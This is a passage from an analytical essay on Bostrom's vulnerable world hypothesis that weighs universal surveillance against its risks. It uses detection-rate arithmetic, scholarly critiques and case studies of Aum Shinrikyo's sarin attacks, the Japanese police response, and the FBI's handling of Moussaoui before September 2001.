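Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8,200. If each of them tries once to cause mass destruction, and the system independently stops each attempt with probability r, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − r^8,200.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
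|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.82 | 56% |
| 99.999% | 0.082 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0082 | 0.8% |

How reliable a system must be depends on the weapon. With the easy bomb, a system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would still lose about 82 cities, which would be horrific but might leave civilization standing. With a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, even a system that stopped 99.99 per cent would be more likely than not to let at least one attempt through. These figures assume only one attempt per person. If a new group of 8,200 people tried every year, a system that was 99.999 per cent reliable would have a 56 per cent chance of failing at least once within ten years.

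Real failures would be correlated. One software fault or corrupt monitoring station could leave many people undetected at once, and plotters would look for the country or building with the worst coverage. The table therefore shows how demanding the task is better than it predicts how often the system would fail. No police force comes near these rates for ordinary crime, although police do not watch what everyone is doing, as this system would.

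A system that misses almost nobody will also suspect many innocent people. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the population, it flags 8.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. At 0.01 per cent, it flags 820,000, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom uses the second ratio when he predicts that, after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly that threshold, the police would jail 99 innocent people for each plotter.

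If there are 8,200 plotters, Bostrom's ratio of 100 innocent prisoners per plotter means imprisoning 820,000 innocent people. A frightened public might well accept that. But the ratio depends on the number of plotters, which nobody would know in advance. If there were only eight in the world, the same false-alarm rate would result in about 100,000 innocent people being flagged for each one.

These figures also count each person only once, but a tag would monitor its wearer every day. With random errors and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent a day, about 294 million innocent people would trigger at least one alarm in a year. At 0.1 per cent a day, the number would be about 2.5 billion. Most alarms might lead only to a question from an officer. If each took ten minutes to resolve, the 8.2 million daily alarms at the higher rate would occupy about 171,000 officers on eight-hour shifts, which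 is manageable worldwide. The greater difficulty is that officers would have an incentive to detain anyone whose case they could not resolve, because releasing a suspect risks a catastrophe, while detaining an innocent person risks a complaint.

### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks a government that waits for a black ball to appear before building the system would often be too late, because the warning might be only hours or days, while the system would take many years to build and make reliable. Governments may not act quickly even on a threat that everyone can see. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them. The world still spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

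He therefore considers building the capacity in advance but using far less than all of it. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to turn the key to put the whole population under surveillance, and he accepts that creating such a system is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes a warning from Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there if someone who didn't respect it came to power.

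Bostrom replies that a design requiring permission from several independent parties, which he calls structured transparency, might make the system harder to misuse. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Even if that risk rose, he thinks it might be worth accepting in return for a general defence against technologies that make mass destruction easy.

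The argument about calm times assumes that the safeguards would survive the next panic. Building a surveillance network takes years. That delay makes surveillance useless against a sudden threat, but it also protects against abuse, because courts, voters and journalists have time to object. A government that inherits a finished network only has to change the rules for using it, so a network on standby gives none of the early warning that the English got from their ban on a peacetime army.

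Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build such a system. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that the drawbacks are weak. He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for laboratory staff and better tracking of dangerous materials.

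### Whether mass destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objected to this silence about the drawbacks. He thinks anyone who looks for new arguments for stronger government should also look for new arguments against it. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he has never seen a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by their theoretical lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. In Sandberg's comparison, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

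The absence of a trend is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, a single discovery that changes everything. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would "never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and dunes of magnesium grains, each under a thin coat of oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, and a planet-wide blaze would seem absurd until someone learned enough chemistry to start one. Once lit, the magnesium would draw oxygen from the carbon dioxide and keep burning.

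Such examples show that people can be unaware of a danger, but not that one exists. Nielsen suggests comparing Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even without stronger policing, technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He says he believed this implicitly for most of his life and is now less sure. Past data cannot show which hypothesis is right, because the years before a black ball is discovered would look the same under both.

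Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason poorly about policy when they focus on extreme and unlikely outcomes. Some extreme scenarios favour more government and others, such as permanent tyranny, favour less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. The best reply is that refusing to weigh them is also a policy, with its own extreme risk. But his point counts against treating Bostrom's thought experiment as if it settled how likely any of these outcomes is.

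The number of people who want mass destruction is just as uncertain. Most terrorists want things they could not enjoy in a ruined world, and some will negotiate. People who want to end civilization for its own sake are rarer, and they may be too isolated or disorganized to succeed. Bostrom replies that in a large enough population some people will do almost anything, and points to hackers who have disabled city services for money or out of curiosity. He grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, but he names two groups that sought biological and nuclear weapons, al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

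The size of the apocalyptic residual greatly affects how reliable a security system must be. If one person in a billion belongs to it, there are about eight such people in the world, and a system that stopped 99 per cent of their attempts would have about an 8 per cent chance of letting one succeed. If the share is one in a million, there are about 8,200 such people, and the system would have to stop 99.999 per cent of attempts to keep the risk that low. Ordinary police work might come much closer to meeting the lower standard. Bostrom offers no measurement to support one in a million, and one would be hard to make, because people who have never had such a weapon haven't shown how they would use it.

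### Whether other defences would do

Some defenders of fast technological progress think societies should look for antidotes. Vaccines, better protective equipment and stronger immune systems could make an engineered pathogen less dangerous without surveillance. Nielsen makes the related point that a recipe for ruin depends on facts about the world as well as on the laws of physics. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. On this view, faster discovery can be safer because the defence will arrive sooner after the threat.

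The weakness of this proposal is that a defence still has to be put in place after it is discovered. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. Bostrom's definition of a black ball also excludes threats that are easy to stop, such as a pathogen that cheap masks would contain in time. Such cases therefore can't be counterexamples to his argument, but the definition gives a government little guidance, because nobody facing a new threat can tell from it whether masks will work.

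In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), the astronomer Ćirković says he thinks Bostrom's urn model treats invention as more random than it is. Engineers build each technology on existing ones, so he proposes that researchers could map possible technologies, work out which branches are dangerous and steer away from them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without monitoring every part because he knows how the parts work together. The comparison is a little too optimistic, since a mechanic works on a machine that other people designed and have repaired many times. A good map would also help anyone who wanted to find a dangerous technology. Bostrom himself notes that risk assessment can raise risk by producing dangerous information.

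In a stronger argument, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates many members of the apocalyptic residual, whose origins Bostrom largely neglects. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion. If he is right, surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism would produce more of the people it was meant to stop. In the worked example, doubling the number of plotters to 16,400 raises the chance of at least one success from 56 to 81 per cent at 99.99 per cent reliability. His main illustration is a novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. He also accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

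Civilization may also fail without a malicious actor. David Manheim's "fragile world" hypothesis, published in 2020, connects existential risk with complexity and fragility. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, similarly suggest that when complex systems collapse, their vulnerabilities and exposure to hazards may matter most. A network that watches for dangerous individuals would not detect that a food system depends on too few ports. In Bostrom's defense, he never offers surveillance as a cure for everything. But money and attention are limited, and a society that relied on one vast computer network for its safety would have another complex system that could fail.

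### Who decides, and who could undo it

Under universal surveillance, someone must decide what counts as a threat. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who defines the "humanity" that security measures are supposed to protect. They argue that powerful states have often presented their own interests as everyone's, and fear that a "global security elite" within the existing hierarchy of states would end up handling protection against existential risks. They also distinguish a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, a condition that might make harm possible later. The distinction matters for surveillance because a government that polices risks can find a reason to watch almost anything.

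Bostrom wants the ability to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. People agree less about the steps that come before. Buying a fermenter or reading about viruses is ordinary behaviour, so someone has to decide which combinations the software should flag. Those decisions would be secret if publishing them would help plotters, so the public could not easily tell when the list of suspicious acts had begun to include organizing a strike. Bostrom also says that his argument does not require the stabilizing power to use only fully legitimate means. In theory, a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

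He needs some power of that kind because a country could refuse to monitor its citizens. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, that refusal would endanger everyone, even if it came from respect for a constitutional right to privacy, and other states would have to compel the country to comply. Critics answer that having the power to solve a problem does not give a government the will to solve it. Many states could stop subsidizing pollution but don't, because the people who benefit are well organized. A world government would face the same lobbies and would have no competitor to embarrass it. It would also want powerful weapons to keep its own subjects from breaking away.

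The most serious objection is that nobody might be able to remove such a government once the wrong people controlled it. Bostrom acknowledges the danger, but even a small annual risk of permanent capture adds up. A risk of 0.5 per cent a year, to take an invented figure, would reach 39 per cent over a century. Anyone who thought capture and catastrophe equally terrible would then have reason to reject a surveillance system that cut the annual risk of catastrophe by less than 0.5 percentage points. A supporter would have to compare the two risks in this way, and Bostrom does not attempt it.

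A supporter could reply that cheap cameras and software will give despots much of this power anyway, and that a permanent tyranny at least leaves people alive who might one day escape it. But escape would be harder than it was under earlier tyrannies, when people could flee to another country or meet in private and agree to resist together. Under a worldwide Panopticon they could do neither without the government's knowledge. A sunset clause would not solve this, because the legislators voting on renewal would wear tags too, so officials who wanted to keep the system could listen to them deciding how to vote.

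## Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese police, 1989 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that Bostrom mentions, made chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The police did not need universal surveillance to find the group, because Aum had a known address, a famous leader and many accusers, and a police laboratory had found traces of sarin near its compound four months before the attack. The case supports giving a guardian more power if the law held the police back, but more power might have changed little if they investigated badly.

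### What Aum did and what officials knew

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in 1984. The Tokyo metropolitan government recognized it in August 1989 as a religious corporation, a status that carries tax advantages. Parents of recruits were already telling the police that Aum kidnapped and beat people. In November, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for such families, disappeared with his wife and infant son. The police found an Aum badge in the house but, according to *Timeline of Events in the "Aum Affair"*, too little evidence to arrest anyone. Aum members had murdered all three, and they confessed only after the 1995 subway attack.

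*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) lists several later warnings. In June 1993, about 100 people in Tokyo's Koto ward complained of fumes from a building thought to belong to the sect. Members later said they had been spreading anthrax. That September, two members pleaded guilty in Australia to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft.

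On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, near a dormitory where three judges lived. The judges were about to rule on a fraud claim against Aum, and all three fell ill. Seven people died and several hundred were hurt. Suspicion fell on a resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. On 9 July, a strong smell spread around Aum's compound in neighbouring Yamanashi prefecture. Police went there, but the sect refused to let them in, and they did not pursue the matter.

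Takashi Kakimi was then head of criminal affairs at the National Police Agency, which supervises Japan's prefectural forces. The Nippon.com review *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* summarizes his 2025 book about the case. By early August 1994 his agency knew that the Matsumoto casualties included a judge hearing a case about Aum, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. The Kanagawa police, who were investigating the Sakamoto disappearance, had found a reference to sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the attack. At the end of September they passed on a complaint about fumes that had killed plants near the compound. The agency ordered soil samples on 7 October, and on 16 November its laboratory found sarin residue in them.

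*Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the traces on 1 January 1995. That month Kyle Olson, an American weapons specialist, judged that unnamed terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next. On 28 February, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, the brother of a follower, to get money out of him. Kariya, who worked at a Tokyo notary's office, died in captivity. The police planned a large raid for 22 March, but Aum's leaders learned of it. Kakimi reports that six followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so one of them may have tipped off the sect.

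On 20 March, during the morning rush, members released sarin on five trains on three lines. All five were due within a few minutes at Kasumigaseki station, which serves Japan's main ministries and the police headquarters. The Senate staff counted 12 dead and 5,500 injured. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, counting as injured those who received victims' benefits. The review of Kakimi's book gives 14 dead. The Senate staff learned that the Japanese government regarded the attack as a diversion meant to delay the raid. The raid went ahead on 22 March, and by early September the police had arrested 398 followers.

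### Why the police waited

Many people blame the legal protection of religion. Mullins (1997), in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*, explains that the religious corporations law of 1951 was a reaction to the government's suppression of religious groups in the 1930s and 1940s. During that period, the police used a security law against communists and radical socialists, and later against believers. The 1951 law was based on the assumption that registered groups did good, and it did not require them to send their accounts to any authority. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who campaigned against Aum, urged officials to stop treating a group's religious character as a reason not to act, which suggests that some had done so.

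Religious status gave no immunity from criminal law. A court convicted Aum members of land-law offences in October 1990, and in September 1994 the police in Miyazaki charged the sect with taking an innkeeper's money. Memories of repression may have made senior officers timid. If so, that was a harmful effect of past abuse, though nobody can measure it, and changing the statute might not have made them bolder.

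There is better evidence that the division of the police caused delay. In Kakimi's account, only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction over Aum's suspected crimes. The national agency wanted to send elite Tokyo investigators, but Tokyo had no Aum case until Kariya's abduction. By then 104 of the 124 days between the laboratory result and the subway attack had passed. The police scheduled the raid for 22 days after the abduction. At that pace, a raid prompted by the laboratory result would have come on 8 December. This date is probably too optimistic, because the police must have done some of the preparation over the winter.

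These boundaries were partly a check on power, since the American occupation had broken up the centralized police that served the wartime state. They were easier to cross than Kakimi's account suggests. The Police Act already let one prefecture ask another for officers, who could then use their powers there. Tokyo also had its own warning in the Koto ward complaints. Kakimi was the most senior official overseeing the investigation, so he had an interest in blaming the structure of the police.

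Japan also had no law against making or possessing sarin until April 1995, when it was preparing to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before then, the police could not arrest someone for either act alone, but they could investigate the seven deaths at Matsumoto as murder. Prosecutors later charged members who had worked on Aum's sarin plant with preparing to commit murder, which was already a crime. The lack of a sarin law would have hindered the police much more against a group that had made a weapon but never used it, especially if they could not prove its purpose.

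The police's suspicion of Kono explains some of the delay in the summer of 1994. Nothing found in his house could have produced the gas, but the Nagano police fixated on him and neglected other explanations. Within about six weeks, Kakimi had received a different report from the head of the same force, so the mistake cannot explain the delay that winter. The treatment of Kono also counts against the idea that Japanese police were generally too careful of suspects' rights. They quickly pursued a private citizen on weak evidence, while a sect with lawyers and a compound could turn them away at the gate.

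Poor investigation accounts for more of the lost time. The police had the badge from the Sakamoto house and, according to the review, a tip-off from an Aum follower, yet the case remained unsolved for almost six years. Japanese experts told the Senate staff that official inaction had made the sect feel invincible. Naofumi Miyasaki of Japan's National Defense Academy told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that the government had overlooked Aum's capacity for weapons of mass destruction for more than five years. The Senate chronology has the chemical work starting in 1993, so his figure fits the period of the sect's violence better than the period of its chemical weapons work.

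The officials had one good reason for caution, which was their fear that officers would die in a raid on a nerve-agent plant. They also needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. Aum responded to the planned raid with a massacre, and it might have responded to an earlier one the same way. An early raid was therefore risky too, but waiting gave the sect more time to prepare and more chances to learn of the police's plans.

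### What the police could already do

At each date the police had lawful options, and some of the more intrusive ones would have required new powers:

| Date | Evidence | Lawful step not taken | Step that needed a new power |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | The Sakamotos missing, an Aum badge in their house | Pursue Aum members as suspects in a kidnapping | Bug the sect's buildings in case someone talked |
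| 9 July 1994 | Fumes near the compound, 12 days after Matsumoto | Test soil outside the compound | Enter on the strength of the smell alone |
| Early August 1994 | A judge among the casualties, chemical purchases, the newsletter | Run one investigation of Aum for the Matsumoto murders | Make suppliers report all such purchases |
| 16 November 1994 | Sarin residue in the soil | Seek a warrant for the murders and borrow Tokyo officers | Arrest people merely for making sarin |
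| 28 February 1995 | Kariya's abduction | Raid sooner than 22 March | None |

The clearest missed opportunity was to test the soil earlier. Officers could have collected samples outside the compound without entering it or asking a judge. The samples taken in October produced a result 40 days after the order. At that speed, an order on 9 July would have produced a result by 18 August, about three months earlier. The police would then have had the result seven months before the subway attack instead of four.

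A judge might not have approved a search in August, because the evidence was still circumstantial, but by November the case for a warrant was strong. The review's summary of the following weeks describes officials' worries about manpower, safety and jurisdiction, and does not mention a judge refusing a request. Abolishing the warrant requirement would have saved little time, because the police were not waiting for a warrant.

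Legal restraint therefore seems to have caused only a small part of the delay. Divided jurisdiction contributed, but there was a lawful way around it. In December 1994, sect members killed Tadahiro Hamaguchi in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent. From the laboratory result through the subway attack, the sect killed at least 15 people: Hamaguchi, Kariya and the 13 in the official count of subway deaths. A raid in December might not have saved all of them, but it would have come before most of the deaths.

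In Mann's terms, the police mostly lacked infrastructural power. They had too few protective suits, too few investigators in the right places and no quick way to combine their files. A government can fix all of this without letting police search buildings on the basis of a rumour. Officers' reluctance to confront a religious group is harder to fix, because new powers don't help if officers are unwilling to use them.

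### Whether Aum's failures bought time

The police had so many chances partly because Aum kept failing. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in the second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo*, used insiders' accounts to study the group's difficulties in developing chemical and biological weapons. The first edition (2011) concluded that the biological programme failed, but that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. That capability makes the police delay look worse, because the sect could have carried out a better-executed attack.

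The 1993 anthrax release caused complaints about a smell but no known cases of anthrax. If it had worked, Tokyo might have suffered a biological attack 21 months before the subway attack. The authorities would not yet have had the Matsumoto deaths to investigate or the soil to test, so their best chance of preventing it would have been to solve the Sakamoto murders, an ordinary crime with an obvious group of suspects.

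Aum's accidents also gave the police evidence. The smell in July 1994 followed a sarin spill. A more competent group would have contained the spill, leaving no dead plants and perhaps no residue, and the police would have had to rely on purchases and informers. Aum's failures gave the police more time and a reason to look at the compound. A group that made no such mistakes and had never murdered a critic could have had its weapon ready before the police knew the group existed.

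Weak policing and press reports may have made the subway attack less deadly. Officers had never got past the sect's gate, but Aum could not tell how much they knew. The Senate staff relay a suggestion that Aum destroyed the truck it had used at Matsumoto because it feared the police would come back after the spill. That left the sect without its only tested means of delivery. After the newspaper report in January, members also destroyed most of their nerve agent, and they made the subway batch in a hurry. Experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died if that batch and its delivery had been better.

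Commentators disagree about how far the case applies to other groups. *Globally Aum* (Reader 2012) recounts Olson's testimony that Aum was not very competent, and that its ability to make such weapons in secret showed others could do the same. David Rapoport, a scholar of terrorism, thought it wildly inaccurate to say that Aum had opened a new era and warned against neglecting conventional weapons. Reader finds some of the language at the Senate hearings exaggerated. One group is too little evidence for either inference. Aum repeatedly failed despite having about $1 billion in assets and trained scientists, so money and education did not guarantee success with the methods of the 1990s. Its failures are weak evidence about a future technology that removes the difficult steps.

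### Japan's laws after the attack

Japan needed no new legal power for its first action against Aum as an organization. Existing law allowed a court to dissolve a religious corporation if the group had broken the law and clearly done serious harm to public welfare. The Tokyo District Court dissolved Aum as a religious corporation on 30 October 1995, and Aum's appeal failed on 19 December. Aum lost its tax advantages, but its members could still worship together and run businesses. The court later discarded the case file, so anyone reviewing the order now lacks the full record. *Tokyo Court Discarded Records on Aum Breakup Order in 2006* (Jiji Press, 2022) reports that the court admitted it had no proper system for preserving important records at the time.

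The Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the religious corporations law on 8 December 1995. The amendment put groups active in more than one prefecture under the Education Ministry and required religious corporations to submit annual reports on their officers, property and finances. Officials could also demand more information and question a group's representatives. Most religious bodies opposed the change, arguing that criminal law already covered violence. Mullins reports that many observers thought the Liberal Democratic Party wanted to weaken Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist movement that supported the main opposition party. *Twice Bitten, Once Shy* (Klein 2012) describes the effect on most religious groups as collateral damage and "collective punishment". If the observers were right, politicians used a measure meant to prevent mass murder against a rival less than nine months after the subway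 attack. The reports would also have been a poor defence against Aum, which had murdered its critics and was unlikely to report honestly.

The government then considered a much harsher measure, the Subversive Activities Prevention Act of 1952, a Cold War law directed chiefly at communists. Applying it could have barred Aum's members from recruiting, raising funds and publishing their teachings. The Public Security Intelligence Agency asked to use the law against Aum in July 1996. The law required a political motive and a strong likelihood of further violence, and critics doubted that Aum's case met either condition. They also suspected the agency of seeking a new role for itself, since its staff had fallen from 2,000 to 1,750 since the 1970s. Mullins compares it with the prewar Special Police, which turned to religious groups after dealing with the communists.

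On 31 January 1997 the Public Security Commission, the separate body that had to approve the order, unanimously refused because there was too little evidence of future danger. The commission had checked an agency that badly wanted the order, and the refusal does not seem to have led to any deaths. Asahara was in custody, the courts had frozen Aum's assets, and the sect has carried out no further mass attack. But the commission made its decision after the emergency, when Aum was much weaker, and it might have been less firm in April 1995, when Tokyo was full of police in gas masks.

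In 1999 the Diet passed a narrower law for groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. The commission may place such a group under observation for up to three years, and may renew the order if the intelligence agency asks and the grounds still exist. The group must report its members and assets every three months. Agency officers may inspect its premises, and refusing them entry is a crime.

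The commission made the first order in January 2000 and has renewed it eight times. The current term ends on 31 January 2027. On 2 November 2026 the agency applied for a ninth renewal, covering the successor groups Aleph, Hikari no Wa and a third known as Yamada's group. *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported the request the next day, before the commission had ruled. The agency had carried out 106 inspections since January 2024. On 27 October nine officers inspected a Yokohama building for more than seven hours, the agency's 27th inspection there, and found photographs of Asahara and recordings or texts of his sermons.

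These renewals resemble a sunset clause, except that a commission decides them instead of the legislature. The power has not lapsed so far. The 1999 law sets the same test for every extension, whereas Ackerman's proposal requires a larger majority each time. The agency maintains that Asahara still has absolute influence over the groups, although Japan executed him in 2018. It cites two groups' open devotion to him as evidence, and it treats Hikari no Wa's distance from him as concealment. A successor group might be dangerous in either case, but it is hard to see how a harmless one could prove that it was harmless.

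Aleph is also barred from using certain buildings or accepting gifts for six months from 21 September 2026, under the eighth such order against it. The commission explained in its statement *談話* (2026) that Aleph had omitted required information from two reports that year, which made it hard to judge how dangerous the group was. It said it had considered basic rights and whether the restrictions were necessary and proportionate. The order therefore did not require proof that Aleph was planning an attack. This is a sensible response to a group that hides what it is doing, but it also allows a security institution to justify restrictions by uncertainty alone, which it can always find.

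People affected by the law can go to court. *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Asahara's second son sued after the agency tried to inspect his home in March 2025. He denies ever belonging to Aleph and is asking the court to declare this and award him 3 million yen in damages. The government calls him Aleph's de facto ruler. In its September order, the commission decided the question he had put to the court, finding that he was an officer and member of the group.

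The 1999 law would not have helped much in 1994, because it applies only after a group has committed mass murder. Nobody could have used it to enter the Yamanashi compound before the Matsumoto attack, and afterwards officials would first have had to show that Aum was responsible. Japan's new National Intelligence Bureau, which first met on 31 July 2026, is more relevant to the problem of scattered files because it collects information from the police, the defence ministry and other bodies. Officials justified it by citing foreign spies, terrorism and the theft of technology, while critics quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *New intelligence body meets in 'spy paradise' Japan* (2026) fear government overreach and a loss of privacy. In 1994 such an office might have brought together the casualty list from Nagano, the newsletter from Kanagawa and the dead plants from Yamanashi by the end of the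 summer, but someone would still have had to order the soil test.

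## How much warning there is: the September 2001 plot and nuclear missile alerts

The Japanese police had months in which to ask a judge for a warrant, while the officers outside the warehouse had one night. A guardian has to recognize a threat, get permission and act, all within the warning time. If recognition takes r, permission p and action a, a check that requires permission fits when r + p + a is less than the warning time W. The most time a legislature can allow for permission is therefore W − r − a. Some invented but realistic figures show how much this varies:

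| | Bomb plot | Missile from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 30 days | 28 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Recognizing the threat | 10 days | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Acting | 2 days | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Left for permission | 18 days | 10 minutes | −7 minutes |

A judge who takes two days to consider the bomb plot uses a ninth of the time available. The missile from another continent leaves time to telephone one or two people. With the submarine missile, the guardian is seven minutes late even if it consults nobody. Recognizing a threat an hour sooner helps as much as getting permission an hour sooner, so a guardian that complains about warrants should first show that it isn't losing the time elsewhere.

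### Twenty-six days in Minneapolis

On 15 August 2001 a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis called the FBI about a student named Zacarias Moussaoui. Moussaoui had paid more than $8,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator, had no pilot's licence, and said he only wanted to learn to take off and land. Immigration agents arrested him the next afternoon for overstaying his permitted visit by 12 weeks. The hijackers attacked New York and Washington 26 days after his arrest.

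Moussaoui refused to let the agents search his laptop, so they needed a warrant. To get a criminal warrant, they had to show probable cause to believe the laptop held evidence of a crime. They could also apply to a secret court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act by showing probable cause that Moussaoui was an agent of a "foreign power", a term that includes terrorist groups.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) describes what happened next. On about 21 August, a unit chief at FBI headquarters warned Minneapolis against seeking a criminal warrant first, because if that failed, the intelligence court might suspect the FBI of turning to it to get around the failure. The next day, French officials linked Moussaoui to a man who had died fighting for Ibn Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya. A headquarters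 supervisor replied that Minneapolis needed a link to a "recognized" foreign power, meaning one the government had named to the court in an earlier case.

Minneapolis sent its formal request on 25 August. The accompanying memorandum warned that nobody knew how far Moussaoui's plan had advanced (FBI, 2001). On 28 August the FBI's chief national security lawyer heard an oral summary and said the evidence was too weak, so the request never reached the Justice Department office that prepared applications to the court, or the court itself.

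The FBI spent the remaining 14 days arranging to deport Moussaoui to France, where the police could search his belongings. Nobody reconsidered seeking a criminal warrant, although doing so could no longer hurt an application for an intelligence warrant. The headquarters supervisor was still arranging the deportation by email 12 minutes before the first aircraft hit the World Trade Center. The FBI obtained a criminal warrant later that day, but the agents could by then cite the attacks, so this doesn't prove that a judge would have granted one in August.

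### What used up the time

No judge received a request for the search before the attacks, so the courts did not delay it. The law still deserves some of the blame, because it required a link to a foreign power and so did not cover a man acting alone, however dangerous he was. James Baker, who later headed the Justice Department office, told investigators that the case for an intelligence warrant was "not a slam dunk".

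But the statute did not require a "recognized" foreign power. Its legislative history allowed for a group of two or three people, and Baker thought the FBI might have argued that Moussaoui and his associates qualified as such a group. Nobody working on the case considered this. Headquarters was guessing what Baker's office would accept. The legal adviser in Minneapolis guessed that local prosecutors would demand more than probable cause, which the prosecutors later disputed. Under department rules, agents on an intelligence case needed special permission to discuss it with prosecutors, so they could not just ask. Congress relaxed this separation in October 2001.

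Accountability had also made officials timid. In 2000 the Justice Department told the intelligence court about errors in roughly 75 applications. The court later barred an FBI supervisor from appearing before it, and the department opened a misconduct inquiry. In June 2001 the headquarters supervisor wrote to the Minneapolis case agent, "There are a few folks looking for scalps these days." The court had good reason to demand accuracy, but some officials will stop applying if they are punished for faulty applications and not for failing to apply.

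Poor sharing of information probably did more harm than either the law or the misreading of it. The FBI hand-delivered a request about Moussaoui to the British government on 21 August, but the British did not treat it as a priority. On 13 September they reported that he had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was already cooperating with American investigators, also recognized Moussaoui from the camps. The FBI learned this only after the attacks, although it did not need a warrant to show Ressam a photograph. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the American government, concluded that either piece of information would have "broken the logjam".

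A search might not have stopped the attacks. Moussaoui's belongings contained no plan and nothing that linked him directly to the hijackers. Investigators later connected him to Ramzi Binalshibh, an al-Qaeda organizer who had sent him money, but making that connection in August would have required quick help from Germany. The Commission thought publicity about the arrest might have derailed the plot, and the government could have announced the arrest without a warrant.

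Counting from the arrest also understates how much warning there was. In March 2000 the CIA learned from a cable that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a future hijacker, had flown to Los Angeles that January. Several people opened the cable and did nothing. An analyst found it again on 21 August 2001 and immediately saw its importance. A week later, FBI headquarters asked the New York office to find Hazmi's associate Khalid al-Mihdhar, but marked the request "routine". That gave the office 30 days, until 27 September, which was 16 days after the attacks.

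The FBI's New York office gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead. A more experienced criminal investigator wanted to join, but a headquarters analyst told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it. According to the 9/11 Commission, she had misunderstood the rules. He could have searched for Mihdhar under an existing criminal case about the bombing of an American warship. A clear rule and someone available to interpret it would have saved more time here than a new power to search.

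### How long plots last

Most terrorist plots known to the police leave enough time to go to a judge. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, identified 35 jihadist plots against Americans that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. For 30 of them, he could set an earliest and a latest possible start date. He estimated that the average plot lasted 270 days and that 95 per cent lasted between 33 and 750 days. He modelled a plot as two successive stages of random length, averaging 135 days each, which implies that about 2 per cent of plots last less than 30 days and 0.1 per cent less than a week.

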